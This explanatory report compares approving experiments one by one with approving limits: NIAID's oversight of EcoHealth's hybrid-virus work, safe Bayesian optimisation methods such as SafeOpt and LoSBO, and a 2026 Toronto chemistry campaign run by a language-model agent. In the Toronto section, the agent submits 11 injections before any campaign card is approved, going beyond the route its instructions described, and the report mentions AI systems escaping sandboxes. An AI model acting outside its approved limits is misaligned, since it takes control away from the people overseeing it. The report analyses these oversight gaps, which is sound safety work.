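If NIAID had approved each hybrid-virus experiment individually, it would very probably have approved the one at issue. Its staff had reviewed this type of work in 2016 and 2018 and found it acceptable both times, and the result surprised even the scientists who got it.

Separate approval would have helped with the next experiment. EcoHealth would have had to submit the last result to get approval, so a late report would have halted the work instead of going unnoticed. Delay and inattention, the two failures the auditors documented best, would have mattered much less. But the reviewer would still have depended on Wuhan's measurements and on somebody's definition of growth. It is also unclear how much work there was to halt, since EcoHealth says nobody repeated the experiment.

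Approving each experiment separately is slow. In 2016, NIAID took 40 days from its first question to its decision on whether one plan fell under the pause. At that pace, a laboratory that waited for approval of each experiment could run about nine a year. A faster rule would keep the project approval but bar further work with a new hybrid until NIAID had confirmed in writing that it had seen the growth figures. Most experiments would produce unremarkable figures and get a quick reply. This is close to EcoHealth's original offer, except that the work would stop by default rather than at the researchers' discretion.

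### What US reviewers approve now

Under the framework HHS adopted in December 2017, the funding agency refers a proposal to the department for review if it can reasonably anticipate that the research will create, transfer or use a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential. Whether a project is reviewed therefore depends on a forecast made before it starts. NIAID referred none of the three EcoHealth grants the inspector general examined, although its own procedure required staff to "err on the side of inclusion" when deciding which proposals needed a closer look.

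In May 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published a single policy to replace this framework and the older rules on dual-use research, meaning work that could also help someone do harm. It sorts research into two categories by the agents involved and the outcomes researchers can reasonably anticipate. The scientist in charge makes the first assessment, the institution reviews it, and the funder decides. Projects in the more dangerous category also go to the department. Scientists must keep reassessing as the work proceeds, so a surprising result can bring a project back for review, but the scientist still has to notice and report it.

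The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. The order ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern, including China, and suspends it elsewhere until a new policy is ready. It gave the White House office 120 days, until early September 2025, to revise or replace the 2024 policy, with stronger independent oversight, audits and enforcement. As of early October 2026, there is no confirmation that a replacement is in force.

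American reviewers therefore still mainly assess projects. They look at individual experiments only as part of a proposal, to judge what they might produce, and they learn the results from the researchers' own reports. The order gives results somewhat more weight, because its definition of dangerous research covers work that achieves certain outcomes as well as work that seeks them. It also lets agencies bar an institution from life-science grants for up to five years if it breaks the terms. A penalty for concealing a result gives a laboratory a reason to report it if the laboratory thinks someone might find out, but withdrawing funding because of the result itself gives the laboratory a reason not to measure.

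## Search methods that promise to stay within a safety threshold

The growth limit on the Wuhan grant could take effect only after a virus had crossed it. For experiments with adjustable settings, such as temperature or magnet current, engineers have written search software that tries to predict which experiments would cross a limit and skip them. The best-known method, SafeOpt, adds this protection to Bayesian optimisation and comes with a mathematical guarantee that a reviewer could sign off on.

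### How Bayesian optimisation picks the next experiment

Suppose the chemist uses only catalyst A and lets software choose the temperature, from 30 to 80 °C in steps of 10 °C. He has already run the reaction at 40 °C and 50 °C, with yields of 45% and 55%.

The software fits a Gaussian process to these results. This statistical model gives every untried setting a mean, which is the best guess of the result, and a standard deviation, which is how far off the guess is likely to be. In this made-up case, the model starts with a mean yield of 50% and a standard deviation of 15 points at every temperature. It also assumes that similar temperatures give similar yields, with a correlation of 0.88 between temperatures ten degrees apart and 0.61 between those twenty degrees apart.

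The software then scores each setting. A common score adds two standard deviations to the mean:

$$\text{score}(x) = \mu(x) + 2\sigma(x).$$

A high mean promises a good yield. A high standard deviation promises information, since the result could change the model a lot.

| Temperature | 30 °C | 60 °C | 70 °C | 80 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 38.3% | 61.7% | 62.0% | 58.1% |
| Standard deviation | 4.4 | 4.4 | 9.9 | 13.3 |
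| Score | 47 | 71 | 82 | 85 |

The next run is therefore at 80 °C. Suppose it yields 48%. The software refits the model, and at 70 °C the mean falls from 62% to 55% and the standard deviation from 9.9 to 3.7. The highest score is now at 60 °C, so the following run is at that temperature. The cycle repeats until the budget runs out or the results stop improving.

Bayesian optimisation needs few experiments, so it is popular where experiments are expensive. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's optimisation service, which uses the method, has worked on more than 70 million problems.

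### Why the search goes to the edge

In the example, the software jumped to the hottest permitted temperature, although the model predicted a lower yield there than at 60 or 70 °C. A setting at the edge has data on at most one side, so its standard deviation is usually large, which raises its score. If yield rises with temperature, the search will find high yields there and stay near the limit.

The region near the limits also takes up more of the permitted space as the number of settings grows. With one adjustable setting, 10% of the permitted range lies within a twentieth of its width of a limit. With ten settings, 65% of the permitted space lies that close to at least one limit.

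Searches can drift toward the edge of their range even when there is nothing to gain there. *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters* describes simulated searches for the best electrical stimulation of a patient's brain. When the treatment effects were small, as they usually are in neurology and psychiatry, standard methods performed poorly because they sampled the boundaries too often. The study also notes that slightly too much current in the wrong place can start a seizure.

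A reviewer who approves "30 to 80 °C" should therefore expect early runs at 80 °C, and perhaps many of them. A search can put half its runs into the most dangerous hundredth of the permitted space this way, as in the calculation about concentrated risk. If anyone knows what happens at the corners of the space, she can check them before she signs. SafeOpt is meant for cases where nobody knows what happens there.

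### SafeOpt: limits that widen with the results

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) considers an unknown function $f$ that gives the true result at each setting. The search should find a setting where $f$ is high without ever running one where $f$ is below a threshold $h$. It starts from at least one setting already known to be safe.

After each experiment, SafeOpt updates the Gaussian process and calculates an interval for each setting, from a lower bound $\ell(x)$ to an upper bound $u(x)$. The intervals can only shrink. The method also needs a steepness limit $L$, which is the most that $f$ can change between settings one unit apart. A new setting $x'$ joins the safe set if some setting $x$ that is already in the set satisfies

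$$\ell(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h,$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two. In words, even if the result at $x$ is as bad as its interval allows, and $f$ falls as steeply as it can on the way to $x'$, the result at $x'$ will still be above the threshold.

Within the safe set, the software considers only settings that could be the best or could enlarge the set. It runs the one with the widest interval.

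In a made-up example, a magnet steers a beam of particles down an accelerator's pipe. The magnet's knob has settings from 0 to 10. Operators want as much of the beam as possible to get through, and if less than 60% does, the rest can damage the pipe. They know setting 5 is safe, and they believe turning the knob one notch never changes the share that gets through by more than 5 percentage points. The model's starting estimate is 70%, give or take 10 points, and it assumes a typical reading error of 1 point. Its length-scale, which sets how quickly the correlation between settings fades, is four notches. Its intervals extend two standard deviations on either side of its estimate.

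**Round 1.** Only setting 5 is in the safe set, so the software runs it, and 74% of the beam gets through. The interval for setting 5 is now 72 to 76. Two notches away, the worst case is 72 − 10 = 62, which is above 60. Three notches away, it is 57, which is below 60, so the safe set becomes settings 3 to 7.

In round 2, the intervals at settings 3 and 7 both run from 64 to 83, wider than those in between. The software picks 7 at random from the two, and 82% gets through. The lower bound at 7 rises to just under 80. The worst case three settings away is therefore about 65, so settings 8, 9 and 10 join the safe set.

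**Round 3.** The interval at 8 runs from 80 to 88, at 9 from 78 to 92, and at 10 from 74 to 95. The software runs setting 10, the end of the knob's range, and 78% gets through. The model's estimate of the best setting is now 8, at about 82%.

Settings 0 to 2 are outside the safe set because the readings so far don't rule out a result under 60% there. If the best setting were 1, and a dangerous dip separated it from the safe set, SafeOpt would never find it. Sui and colleagues accept this and promise only to find the best setting that the search can reach safely.

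Their theorem says that if the assumptions hold, then

$$P\big(f(x_t) \ge h \text{ for every experiment } t\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

If the experimenter sets $\delta = 0.01$, at least 99 campaigns in 100 would have no unsafe experiments, however many experiments each contained. A reviewer doesn't get this campaign-wide figure from a stack of individual forms marked "0.1%".

SafeOpt also drifts towards an edge, in its case the edge of its own safe set. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), which applied a modified version to small drones, found that the most uncertain settings usually lie on that boundary. The software therefore tends to run the settings whose safety depends most on the assumptions. Suppose the magnet in the example stops working properly above setting 9, and only 40% of the beam gets through at 10. The first two rounds would have looked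 the same, and the software would still have chosen 10.

### What the reviewer would be approving

| Item | In the magnet example | How a reviewer could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold $h$ | 60% of the beam | Evidence on when the pipe suffers damage |
| Starting set | Setting 5 | Records of earlier use |
| Failure probability $\delta$ | 1%, say | Her own judgement of what is acceptable |
| Steepness limit $L$ | 5 points per notch | Operators' experience, simulation, physics |
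| Norm bound $B$ | No everyday unit | No established method |

The first three items are decisions that safety reviewers make routinely. The last two describe how smooth the unknown function is. The norm of a function is a single number, defined relative to the chosen Gaussian process, that grows as the function becomes larger or more jagged. SafeOpt needs an upper bound on the norm, $B$, to calculate how wide the intervals must be for the guarantee to hold. The reviewer also approves the model's assumptions about noise and about how similar neighbouring settings are.

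The person approving the rule doesn't have to predict which experiments the software will choose, because the guarantee covers any choice inside the safe set. She is approving limits, as with "catalysts A to F, 30 to 80 °C", except that these limits expand according to a rule.

Stenger and colleagues distinguish safe Bayesian optimisation from constrained Bayesian optimisation, in which only the final setting has to respect the limits and the search may break them. A protocol that uses constrained optimisation therefore doesn't protect the equipment during the search, though it may sound just as careful to a reviewer.

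### The bound nobody can check

In the original paper, the intervals extend $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ standard deviations either side of the mean, where

$$\beta_t = 2B + 300\,\gamma_t \log^3(t/\delta)$$

and $\gamma_t$ measures how much $t$ experiments could reveal about the function. For the magnet, with $\delta = 0.01$, this comes to more than 260 standard deviations even if $B$ is left out. The interval after the first reading would be so wide that the software would never leave setting 5. The worked example moved on only because it used two standard deviations, which has no proof behind it.

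Stenger and colleagues report that most applications also set the multiplier to a constant such as 2 or 3, and that this often voids the guarantee. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, found no implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that did otherwise. To test the effect, they generated 100 random functions with a known norm of 10 and ran each version of the search 10,000 times on each function, with 20 experiments per run.

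| Version | Runs with an unsafe experiment: average | Same, for the worst function | Runs that never got started | Share of the possible gain found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, multiplier fixed at 2 | 3.95% | 28.6% | 1.9% | 89% |
| SafeOpt, $B$ = 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.4% | 3.2% | 89% |
| SafeOpt, $B$ = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.4% | 82% |
| SafeOpt, $B$ = 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.3% | 77% |
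| LoSBO, their alternative | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 91% |

The versions with a stated $B$ used a newer formula that gives much narrower intervals than the original, with $\delta$ set to 1%. With the correct $B$, the guarantee held. With $B$ too low, 13% of campaigns on the worst of the hundred functions contained an unsafe experiment. The average across all hundred was 0.86%, which is below 1%, but the theorem applies to each function separately, and a laboratory has only one.

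Choosing a large $B$ as a precaution doesn't solve the problem. Doubling it from the correct value more than doubled the share of runs that made no progress, and Fiedler and colleagues argue that nobody can tell what counts as large. Mathematicians have many ways to describe the norm that $B$ bounds, but none that turns an engineer's knowledge of a machine into a number. Estimating the norm from trial experiments doesn't work either, because those experiments would already have to be safe. A later paper, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), concludes that as long as safety rests on this bound, it is at present impossible to ensure that SafeOpt-type methods are safe in practice.

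Their alternative, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), leaves the Gaussian process out of the safety decision. It needs only the steepness limit $L$ and a maximum reading error $E$. After a reading $y$ at setting $x$, a new setting $x'$ is safe if

$$y - E - L\,d(x,x') \ge h.$$

With the magnet and $E = 2$, the first reading gives 74 − 2 − 10 = 62 two notches away, so the safe set is again 3 to 7. The search still uses the Gaussian process to pick the next experiment within the safe set, but a bad model now only wastes time. If $L$ and $E$ are right, the search never runs an unsafe setting, so there is no $\delta$ to choose.

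$L$ is the most that one notch could change the result, so a reviewer can ask about it in plain language. That makes it a much better assumption to sign off on, but the answer she gets can still be wrong. In their tests, Fiedler and colleagues obtained $L$ by measuring the slope of the known function on a fine grid and adding 10%. No laboratory can do this with an unknown function. Stenger and colleagues say that finding such a limit in practice is "not trivial", and suggest simulation or a sensitivity analysis. The cliff between settings 9 and 10 would make LoSBO fail too.

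*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) describes a method that keeps the norm bound but deliberately overestimates the norm from the data, and gives a safety proof for it. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) addresses occasional extreme readings, which led older methods to run unsafe settings. In its experiments, including one that tuned a robot arm, the researchers simply set the norm to 1.

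### Accelerators, robots and brains

The method's best-documented physical use is in particle accelerators. Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (*Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*, 2022) adapted it for two machines at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland and tuned up to 16 settings under 224 limits. One of the machines produces a 1.3-megawatt proton beam, which a safety system stops if the reading from any loss monitor exceeds its limit.

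They capped the size of each step, because the systems that stabilise the beam may not keep up with sudden changes. Operators can also watch the predicted safe range during the search and correct the model. Kirschner and colleagues show the need for this with an artificial example in which the model assumed the function was smoother than it was. The predicted safe range was wrong after the first reading, and the software then ran an unsafe setting. Stenger and colleagues cite a similar failure on real hardware, where researchers traced safety violations to wrongly chosen model settings.

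More recent work often protects the machine by simpler means. Kato and Mitsuka (2025), in *Implementation and Deployment of an Injection Tuning Tool Using Bayesian Optimization*, used ordinary Bayesian optimisation at SuperKEKB, a collider in Japan, to adjust three settings that control how particles enter the ring. They confined each search to a small region around the current settings, rather than calculating a safe set, and moved the region towards the best result before the next search. Experienced operators chose the size of the region. The software also moved the magnets in steps of at most 0.0015 millimetres or milliradians.

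They tested the tool on twelve days in November and December 2024. On six of those days, it raised the share of injected particles that stayed in the ring by more than chance would explain. On 25 December, an increase from 54.5% to 68.4% let the collider reach a record beam current. The protection system never had to dump the beam, but twelve days without a dump are weak evidence of safety. The same kind of 95% interval that gave 71% for three patients without a reaction allows a risk of up to 26% a day here.

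A reviewer could hardly have approved these experiments one at a time, because each took 40 to 60 seconds and a single search had 40 of them. But operators could approve a region and a step size before each search, and they can judge those limits from experience.

Leon, Rivera Orona and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization and Extremum Seeking for Drift-Tube Linac Tuning at LANSCE*, also warn that standard Bayesian optimisation can make large, abrupt changes that could be unsafe for an accelerator. At Los Alamos they used it only for the opening stage, then switched to a method that makes small local adjustments, and cut beam losses by about 25%. At another accelerator, ISAC, a metal cup automatically moves into the beam's path when the machine trips (*Operational Accelerator Tuning via Model-Coupled Optics and Bayesian Steering*, 2026), whether or not the optimiser's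 model is right.

Drones and other robots can often survive a mistake too, because an operator can stop the test or a backup controller can take over. The rules of thumb for the multiplier come largely from this kind of work, including the drone study, which used a multiplier of 2 and dropped the steepness limit.

Medical uses have less room for error. Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on recorded data from 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal injuries, where a bad choice of electrodes is often painful. SafeOpt explored a large part of the safe settings, while an ordinary search soon violated the safety threshold. *Real-time Bayesian optimization of deep brain stimulation for personalized cognitive control enhancement* describes software that chose the strength of stimulation for live rats after every trial and settled on a useful strength in all six. The software used only the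 rats' reaction times, and in a patient these may give no warning of a seizure.

Stenger and colleagues give the example of a chemical reactor whose temperature must never pass a critical value. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026), a review of search methods for automated laboratories, cites SafeOpt. The chemist with the six catalysts would need more than the original version of SafeOpt, because it treats a low result as the danger. His danger is high pressure, which may well come with a high yield.

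### Hazards without a sensor

*Bayesian optimization with safety constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2021) extends SafeOpt to cover such cases. The chemist's software would fit one model to yield and another to pressure, and test a temperature only if the second model predicted a pressure safely below 2 bar. He could add models for heat or acidity. The 2016 preprint proves that, with high probability, every listed constraint holds in every experiment.

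Each constraint needs a measurement, a threshold and a smoothness assumption. If catalyst B releases too little toxic gas to raise the pressure noticeably, software that checks only pressure could correctly report that every run stayed within the limit while the chemist breathed in the gas. A list of constraints can also leave out a known hazard, as in the tests at SwissFEL, the X-ray laser in Switzerland. Lost electrons can damage the magnets there, and monitors exist to detect them, but *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019) reports that the tests were mainly concerned with maintaining a minimum pulse energy for the scientists using the laser.

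A guarantee can also stop holding if the function changes. SafeOpt assumes that the function stays the same, so its safe set never shrinks. At SuperKEKB the best settings shift unpredictably over a few hours, so a setting that was safe in the morning might not be safe by evening. Stenger and colleagues describe versions that allow for such changes, including one tested on a drone.

A reviewer of a SafeOpt protocol can ask the laboratory to list everything that could go wrong and the sensor that would detect each problem. Where there is no sensor, she can set a fixed limit that the software may not change, such as a maximum amount of catalyst B. She can do this whether an engineer or an AI agent sets up the optimiser.

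## An AI agent given one approval for a whole campaign: Toronto, 2026

SafeOpt picks each experiment by a formula, so a reviewer who knows its settings can rerun it and see why it made each choice. In the Toronto chemistry campaign, Liu and colleagues used no such formula and let an AI agent built on a language model (software trained to produce text) decide what to measure next. A researcher approved the limits on its choices once, at the start.

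The agent proposed a screen to find good conditions for making a dye, and experimental chemists reviewed it. Chemists then mixed the starting material with an oxidant by hand in 24 small wells of a plastic plate, using six oxidant systems in four amounts each. They also filled four control wells by hand. After 16 hours they added a chemical to stop the reactions, and the agent's campaign began after that. For each measurement, called an injection, an instrument draws a tiny sample from one well, separates the substances in it and identifies them by mass.

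The reactions therefore came from a list that people had read in full, and the single approval covered only the measurements.

### What the card showed

The agent drafts the campaign limits from the researcher's message. They appear on a card in the project's chat room, with buttons to approve or deny.

| Item | In Toronto | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Find the well with the most dye | Nothing |
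| Metric | Dye signal relative to a reference substance added to every well | Nothing |
| Allowed wells | Registered wells on the plate | Blocks any other well |
| Method | One approved seven-minute method | Blocks any other method |
| Injection volume | 0.2 microlitres as standard | Checks it against the approved limits |
| Budget | 20 injections, later 30 | Blocks requests once the agent has used it up |

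The software can't enforce the objective or the metric, but both guide the agent's choices. Some mixtures in this screen used up nearly all the starting material and made very little dye. If the metric had been the amount of starting material consumed, the agent could have stayed within every limit and still recommended the wrong conditions.

The language model chooses the next well based on the objective, the results so far and the remaining budget, and the card contains no rule for this choice. Even without repeats, 20 measurements on 28 wells can be made in more than $7 \times 10^{24}$ orders, too many for anyone to read through. Nobody needed to review them all for safety, because every order consists of the same harmless step on a finished reaction, and checking the worst permitted experiment takes a minute.

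A separate switch in the chat room, labelled "Agent execution", controls whether the agent may act on its own. While it is off, the agent can fill in an injection form but can't submit it. Switching it on also lets the agent register plates and submit single injections outside any campaign. The researcher can switch it off at any time.

Software checks replace the signature on each injection. They confirm that the agent has permission, that the well is on the card and not already waiting, that the method matches, that some budget remains and that the laboratory's records contain the sample. A program on the instrument's own computer then reserves the instrument, checks the method against the laboratory's own list and checks that the queue has room. If a request fails, the agent gets an error message with the reason.

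### The run

The agent made 465 tool calls, most of them presumably to read files and analyse data, since it submitted only 31 injections. The software refused or deferred 12 requests:

- three repeated an identical call
- three were for wells already in the queue
- two clashed with another session on the instrument
- two tried to start a campaign that already existed
- one met a full queue of 20 runs
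- one tried to inject a sample before the researcher had switched the agent on

These are clerical errors, and software is probably better at catching them than a person reading one form after another. All 12 came in the first 52 minutes. None was an attempt to use a forbidden well or an unapproved method, or to exceed the budget. The run therefore tested how the laboratory handles duplicate and clashing requests, but not whether the software would enforce the card's limits.

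The agent submitted 11 injections before the researcher had approved any card. The switch was on, so it could send them one by one, restricted to registered samples and the laboratory's approved methods but with no budget. Liu and colleagues write that nothing can reach the instrument until the researcher approves the card, and the agent's standing instructions describe an approved campaign as its only way to start a run, but the switch allowed runs without one. With these 11 and one blank run during method development, 12 of the 32 injections fell outside the campaign's budget. That did no harm here, but in a campaign with a scarce sample or a toxic reagent, a reviewer who took "20 injections" as the total would have missed more than a third of the injections.

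The campaign used 20 injections. The longest stretch without a message from a researcher lasted 8 hours and 27 minutes, and in that time the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. If a researcher had needed to approve each injection, the instrument would have stood idle for most of those hours. Approving a batch in advance would have kept it running, but the agent couldn't have used results from the batch to choose later injections in it.

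Signing a form for each experiment would probably not have caught anything. Two wells gave no usable data, probably because the sample transfer had failed, and a form would not have shown that. The agent flagged both wells from the measurements. It also excluded a third well from one analysis because the instrument had drawn a poor sample.

Potassium permanganate made far more dye than any other oxidant, and the best well, E4, contained the most permanganate. A separate analysis in the instrument maker's software supported the agent's ranking. Three organic chemists found the agent's identification of the dye consistent with the data, and the team confirmed it with a reference sample they made. However, each condition had only one well, so the experiment doesn't show how much the results would vary if the reactions were repeated.

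### From 20 injections to 30

About 20 minutes after approving the card, the researcher asked the agent to measure every well and raised the budget from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new number was entered in the campaign record without going through the approval step. Liu and colleagues report this as a limitation of their system.

The extra ten injections were unnecessary. Twelve wells already had a measurement, so a budget of 20 was enough for the other 16. The agent used all 20, on those 16 wells and four repeats. The higher limit would have mattered only afterwards, when the researcher asked for the two failed wells to be rerun. The agent resubmitted one, but the software refused it because someone was operating the instrument directly.

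The request to measure every well changed the campaign more than the number did. The approved card described a search in which the agent would decide which wells were worth measuring. After the request, the agent could still choose the order and the repeats, but it could no longer leave a well out. The researcher made this change of purpose in a chat message. At about 15 minutes per injection, the figure Liu and colleagues use in their simulations, only one or two results could have come in since the approval, so the researcher had probably not learned much from the campaign. More likely, the card had never quite described what the researcher wanted.

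The edit also weakens what the first approval means. The researcher signed the card, but the software checks each request against the campaign record. If someone had typed 300 instead of 30 in the record, the checks would have enforced 300 just as strictly. The signature shows what the limits were when the researcher signed, and they bind the agent only as long as nobody edits the record. When NIAID mistakenly left the growth condition out of a grant notice, people could still argue from the earlier notice, but the software uses only the current number.

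The change is defensible because the card exists to restrain the agent, and a researcher who sets a limit may raise it. This defense works in Toronto, where the same researcher approved and ran the campaign. If a safety officer had approved the card and the chemist had run the campaign, the same edit would have overruled the officer without her knowledge. Her risk estimate would also have been out of date, since at a 0.1% risk per run the worst-case bound would have risen from 2% to 3%. One such increase is small, but the system doesn't limit how many times people can raise the limit.

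A proper process for amendments could be quick. The software could issue a new card showing the old limit, the new limit, the number of injections used and the reason for the change, then hold further submissions until the original approver accepts it. Reductions could take effect at once, since they only narrow what the approver has already accepted. At present, the check against duplicate campaigns would block even a second card for the same plate, unless the researcher first abandoned the original one.

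### Replaying the plate

Because the researcher asked for every well, the physical run doesn't show how good the agent is at choosing wells. To test this, Liu and colleagues kept the agent and the checks the same but replaced the instrument with a simulator, which returned the file the real instrument had recorded for each well the agent picked. The agent's language model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The team planned three campaigns at each of nine budgets but ran only one each at budgets of 20 and 28 because large budgets were expensive, for a total of 23 campaigns.

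| Budget (injections) | Campaigns | Campaigns that identified the best well | Chance that a random selection includes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 4% |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 7% |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 14% |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 29% |
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 43% |
| 16 | 3 | 3 | 57% |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 71% |
| 24 | 3 | 3 | 86% |
| 28 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The agent typically reached the best well around its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. That saves nearly two hours of instrument time, while the agent's reasoning took 10 to 24 minutes per campaign at budgets of 8 to 24.

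Three successes out of three are weak evidence, since they are compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%. Random order is also a weak baseline. Each row of the plate holds one oxidant system, with the amounts rising from left to right, and a chemist could exploit this with a one-sentence rule, such as measuring the smallest amount of each oxidant and then working up through the amounts of the best one. On the published absorbance readings, this rule reaches E4 at the ninth injection. Starting with the largest amount of each oxidant gets there at the fifth, or the sixth if the chemist retries a failed well on the way. These figures somewhat overstate how good the rules are, because it is easy to pick a good rule once the answer is known. Still, a reviewer could read either rule before signing, and it isn't clear that the agent beats them. Liu and colleagues leave comparisons with fixed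 schedules, simple heuristics and Bayesian optimisation to future work.

The replay also hides measurement error. With 12 or more injections, the agent recovered the complete ranking of the six oxidant systems every time, but in the physical campaign three of those systems were too close to rank reliably. The simulator returned the same recorded files in every campaign, so any error in them was the same each time, and recovering the ranking shows only that the agent agreed with one set of readings.

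### How the budget changed the search

With a budget of 28 injections, enough to measure every well once, the agent worked through the plate in sequence and didn't reach the best well, E4, until its 21st injection. E4 is the twentieth well in row order, so a plain row-by-row sweep would have reached it at about the same point.

In the replay, the agent had instructions to minimise injections and skip wells whose outcome was already clear. It also had to find the best amount of each oxidant and rank all six systems, which takes many measurements, and it got no credit for finding the best well early. Under those goals, if the budget covers every well, the agent loses nothing by measuring them in order. Liu and colleagues conclude that the budget affects how the agent searches as well as how much it can measure, and that an expert should set it deliberately, with an objective that makes clear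 whether speed or coverage matters more.

The campaign with 28 injections is at best suggestive evidence that a larger budget makes the agent less selective. Fourteen campaigns had eight or more injections. If only one of them swept the plate and the budget had no influence, there would still be a 1 in 14 chance, or about 7%, that it was the one with the largest budget. Some of the others may have swept the plate too, since they only "typically" found the best well around the seventh injection. Liu and colleagues say the observation needs more runs. Two of the three campaigns with four injections had found the best well by the fourth, which also hints that a tight budget makes the agent more selective.

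A good search may reasonably depend on its budget. In the line-cutting problem, allowing a second cut moves the best first cut from 1/2 to 1/3. A statistician can calculate that effect, but with a language model, a reviewer has to run the agent at several budgets to see whether and how its choices change. Under the chemist's one-page plan, by contrast, his robot would start with catalyst A at 30 °C whether the form allowed eleven runs or fifty.

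In the physical campaign, the amendment raised the budget from below the number of wells on the plate to above it. That alone might have turned a selective search into a sweep. But at the same time, the researcher asked for every well, so the two effects can't be separated.

### What the checks don't cover

Liu and colleagues call their checks operational rather than chemical. The checks control which requests reach the instrument but don't screen for dangerous experiments. Little could go wrong with 0.2 microlitres from a finished reaction. The group's next step is to have the agent choose the next reaction too, which an operator or approved machines would prepare. The group also suggests connecting the system to other agents, such as La Agente Óptima, which supervises Bayesian optimisation campaigns and comes from an overlapping group.

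The best well was at the edge of the range, with the most permanganate on the plate, so an agent free to make new mixtures would have good reason to try more. Permanganate is a strong oxidiser that can set organic material alight. E4 contained only about 1.3 milligrams of it, too little to matter, but a card that only listed permanganate as an allowed reagent would not limit the amount. A reviewer would have to add a limit for each well and another for the whole campaign. Liu and colleagues suggest having a chemical-safety agent assess the hazards before a person approves the limits, which would help with hazards chemists already know about.

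An agent can also mistake some physical failures for software errors. The AI company Anthropic is testing a shared specification that lets agents operate laboratory equipment. It reports that researchers at the drug company Genentech had to tell Claude that errors caused by foaming protein samples were physical failures, which no software change would fix. If an agent in Toronto retried a foaming well after the first attempt had finished, the request would pass every check, because the well would be allowed, the method would be right and some budget would be left.

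The emergency stop also remains untested. Nobody used it or the ordinary stop button in the physical campaign. The emergency stop is designed to block new submissions but let an injection already under way finish. Liu and colleagues also have not tested a trigger that pauses the campaign until a person decides what to do. For most of those 8 hours and 27 minutes, then, protection came from the card, the checks and the fact that the measurements were harmless.

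### Cong's default

Le Cong, an associate professor at Stanford and co-founder of LabOS and MedOS, told the biotechnology magazine GEN that self-driving laboratories are a bad idea. He thinks people should set the objectives and limits, govern the risks and interpret the results, while AI carries out the experiments. He recommends adding a sentence to the AI's instructions: "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval." *Agentic Laboratories of the Future* (2026), a preprint containing passages that GEN attributes to Cong and his colleagues, adds that agents should refer uncertainty and failure to people.

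Cong's sentence has different requirements depending on how the protocol is written. If the protocol is "any of these 28 wells, by this method, up to 20 times", it explicitly stated every injection in the Toronto campaign, and none needed approval. If the protocol has to name each injection, the agent needed 20 approvals, and the instrument would have sat idle overnight until they came. The same question arises in a case from Carnegie Mellon University, described by the blog elmerdata.ai in *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*. An agent judged a curve too poor to accept, threw away the plate and ran a new one with the top concentration halved, without asking anyone. The team had designed the workflow to allow that. Under Cong's default, the agent should have asked unless the protocol said it "may change the concentration range".

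The default would have caught the 11 injections before the card, since no campaign protocol covered them. It would not have caught the amendment, because it applies to the AI, and a person raised the budget. It also would not have helped in Rennes, where the sixth dose was on the schedule. To help there, it would also have to halt scheduled steps after an event the protocol doesn't cover. The preprint's advice to refer failures to people comes closer to doing this, but it relies on the agent to recognise a failure.

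Cong's rule is also an instruction, which works only if the model detects that an action is outside the protocol and then requests approval. GEN mentions recent cases in which AI systems broke out of their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. In Toronto, the agent requested an injection before the switch was on, and software outside the model blocked it. A laboratory could put Cong's default into the software instead, so that anything not on the card fails automatically. The Toronto checks already do this for wells, methods and numbers of injections.

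Approving each experiment separately takes time. QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) describes an agent that tuned the lasers of a quantum computer through roughly 12,500 trial settings. At one minute per signature, approving each setting would have taken 26 eight-hour days. According to QuEra, the hardware interface enforced the safety limits independently of the model, and the agent detected and reversed every setting that made the laser lose its target frequency. This is the company's own account, and its argument for relying on limits is strongest where a bad experiment can be undone. elmerdata.ai reports that the agent still sometimes stopped overnight to wait for approval when nobody was there to give it, and that QuEra preferred this to an agent with too little caution.

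Cong and the Toronto group disagree most clearly about who interprets the results. An agent that uses each result to choose the next well has to interpret that result first. If people must interpret it, the work stops after every measurement and they are back to approving each experiment, whatever the protocol allows. Cong worries that an AI left to interpret everything will start making things up. In Toronto, the agent reported the dye signals in the weakest wells as upper limits because it had noticed an impurity, and chemists reviewed its main identifications. That review is practical for 28 wells, but any mistake the chemists caught afterwards would already have influenced the choice of every later measurement.

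## When the decision rule is a language model

In the Toronto campaign the language model chose each well itself, so nobody could have read its rule before signing the card. La Agente Óptima puts ordinary software between the model and the machine. A chemist states a goal in everyday language, and the agent writes a program that runs a Bayesian optimisation campaign and picks the experiments. The agent steps back in when a measurement fails or the campaign has to change. A reviewer can therefore read the rule for the routine experiments, but not how the agent will decide to rewrite it.

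### Twenty-three experiments in five days

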